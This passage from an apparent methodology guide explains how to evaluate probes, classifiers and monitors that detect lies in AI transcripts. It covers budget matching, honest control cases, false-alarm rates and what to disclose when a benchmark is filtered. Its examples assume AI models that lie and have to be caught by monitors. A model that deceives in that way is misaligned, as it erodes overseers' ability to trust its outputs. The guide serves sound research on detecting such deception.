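The comparison also depended on how good the standard probes were. When every probe used only the last token of the text, sparse-autoencoder probes won on 2.2% of the datasets. Their share rose to 19.6% when they could combine information from the whole text while the standard probes still used only the last token. It fell to 8.7% once Kantamneni and colleagues gave the standard probes a good way to use the whole text too.

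The toolkit test takes more work than a comparison of two methods because it requires training every probe for every task. It also needs validation data that resembles the test data. The researchers couldn't use it when they deliberately corrupted the training labels or tested on an unfamiliar kind of text, so they compared single probes directly. In both settings the new probes did no better than logistic regression.

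### Matching budgets and keeping clean cases

Each method should get a similar number of attempts, a similar amount of tuning and access to the same information, unless the researchers want to test the effect of extra access. In the example with random variation, running A a second time caught more extra lies than running B did.

Giving every method the same prompt isn't always fair, however. NAAIMES recommends scoring all outputs by the same rules but allows different prompts when the aim is to measure each model's best performance. It also recommends that evaluators record every change they make while tuning, the reason for it, and its effect on the results. On a filtered benchmark, these records would show whether the researchers had tuned the new method extensively but not the baseline.

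Budgets can be hard to match because methods use different resources. The classifiers that Ivanova and colleagues tested need many training examples but little computing power to run, whereas a monitor needs no training but has to read every new text in full. One solution is to report results at several budgets.

Detection tests also need cases with nothing to find. A detector that flags 40% of all transcripts at random would catch about 40% of the 300 lies that A misses, the same share as B. On 1,000 honest transcripts, it would raise about 400 false alarms, while B would raise 50 at the 5% rate assumed earlier.

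The study that retested Claude Opus 5 gives every flawed problem a valid twin, so that a model can't do well by rejecting everything. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash rejected 17 of 18 flawed problems in one group and none of their twins. Without the twins, its score would be hard to tell apart from that of a model that rejects problems indiscriminately.

Clean cases matter even more when the auditor combines detectors. If A and C each flag 5% of honest transcripts, and their mistakes are unrelated, together they flag nearly 10%. The pair detects 880 lies, but raises almost twice as many false alarms as either detector alone. A fair test would compare the pair with A alone, using a looser cut-off that produces the same number of false alarms. A might then catch just as many lies as the pair.

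Clean cases are often easy to collect, but the test rarely contains them in the same proportion as real use. The auditor should therefore report the detection rate and the false-alarm rate separately, so that others can calculate precision for their own setting.

### What to disclose about a filtered benchmark

A paper that still uses a filtered benchmark should report:

- the exact filtering model, its prompt, the number of attempts and the rule for dropping a case
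- the number of cases before and after filtering, with the discarded cases or a way to reconstruct them
- the baseline's score on the full set and on a fresh run over the retained set
- the new method's score on the discarded set, or on a random sample of it
- any compared models that share an origin or training data with the filtering model
- the share of wrong or disputed answers in a random sample of the retained cases
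- how the filter treated clean cases, and each method's false-alarm rate
- the attempts, training examples and tuning that each method received, and whether any tuning used the test cases
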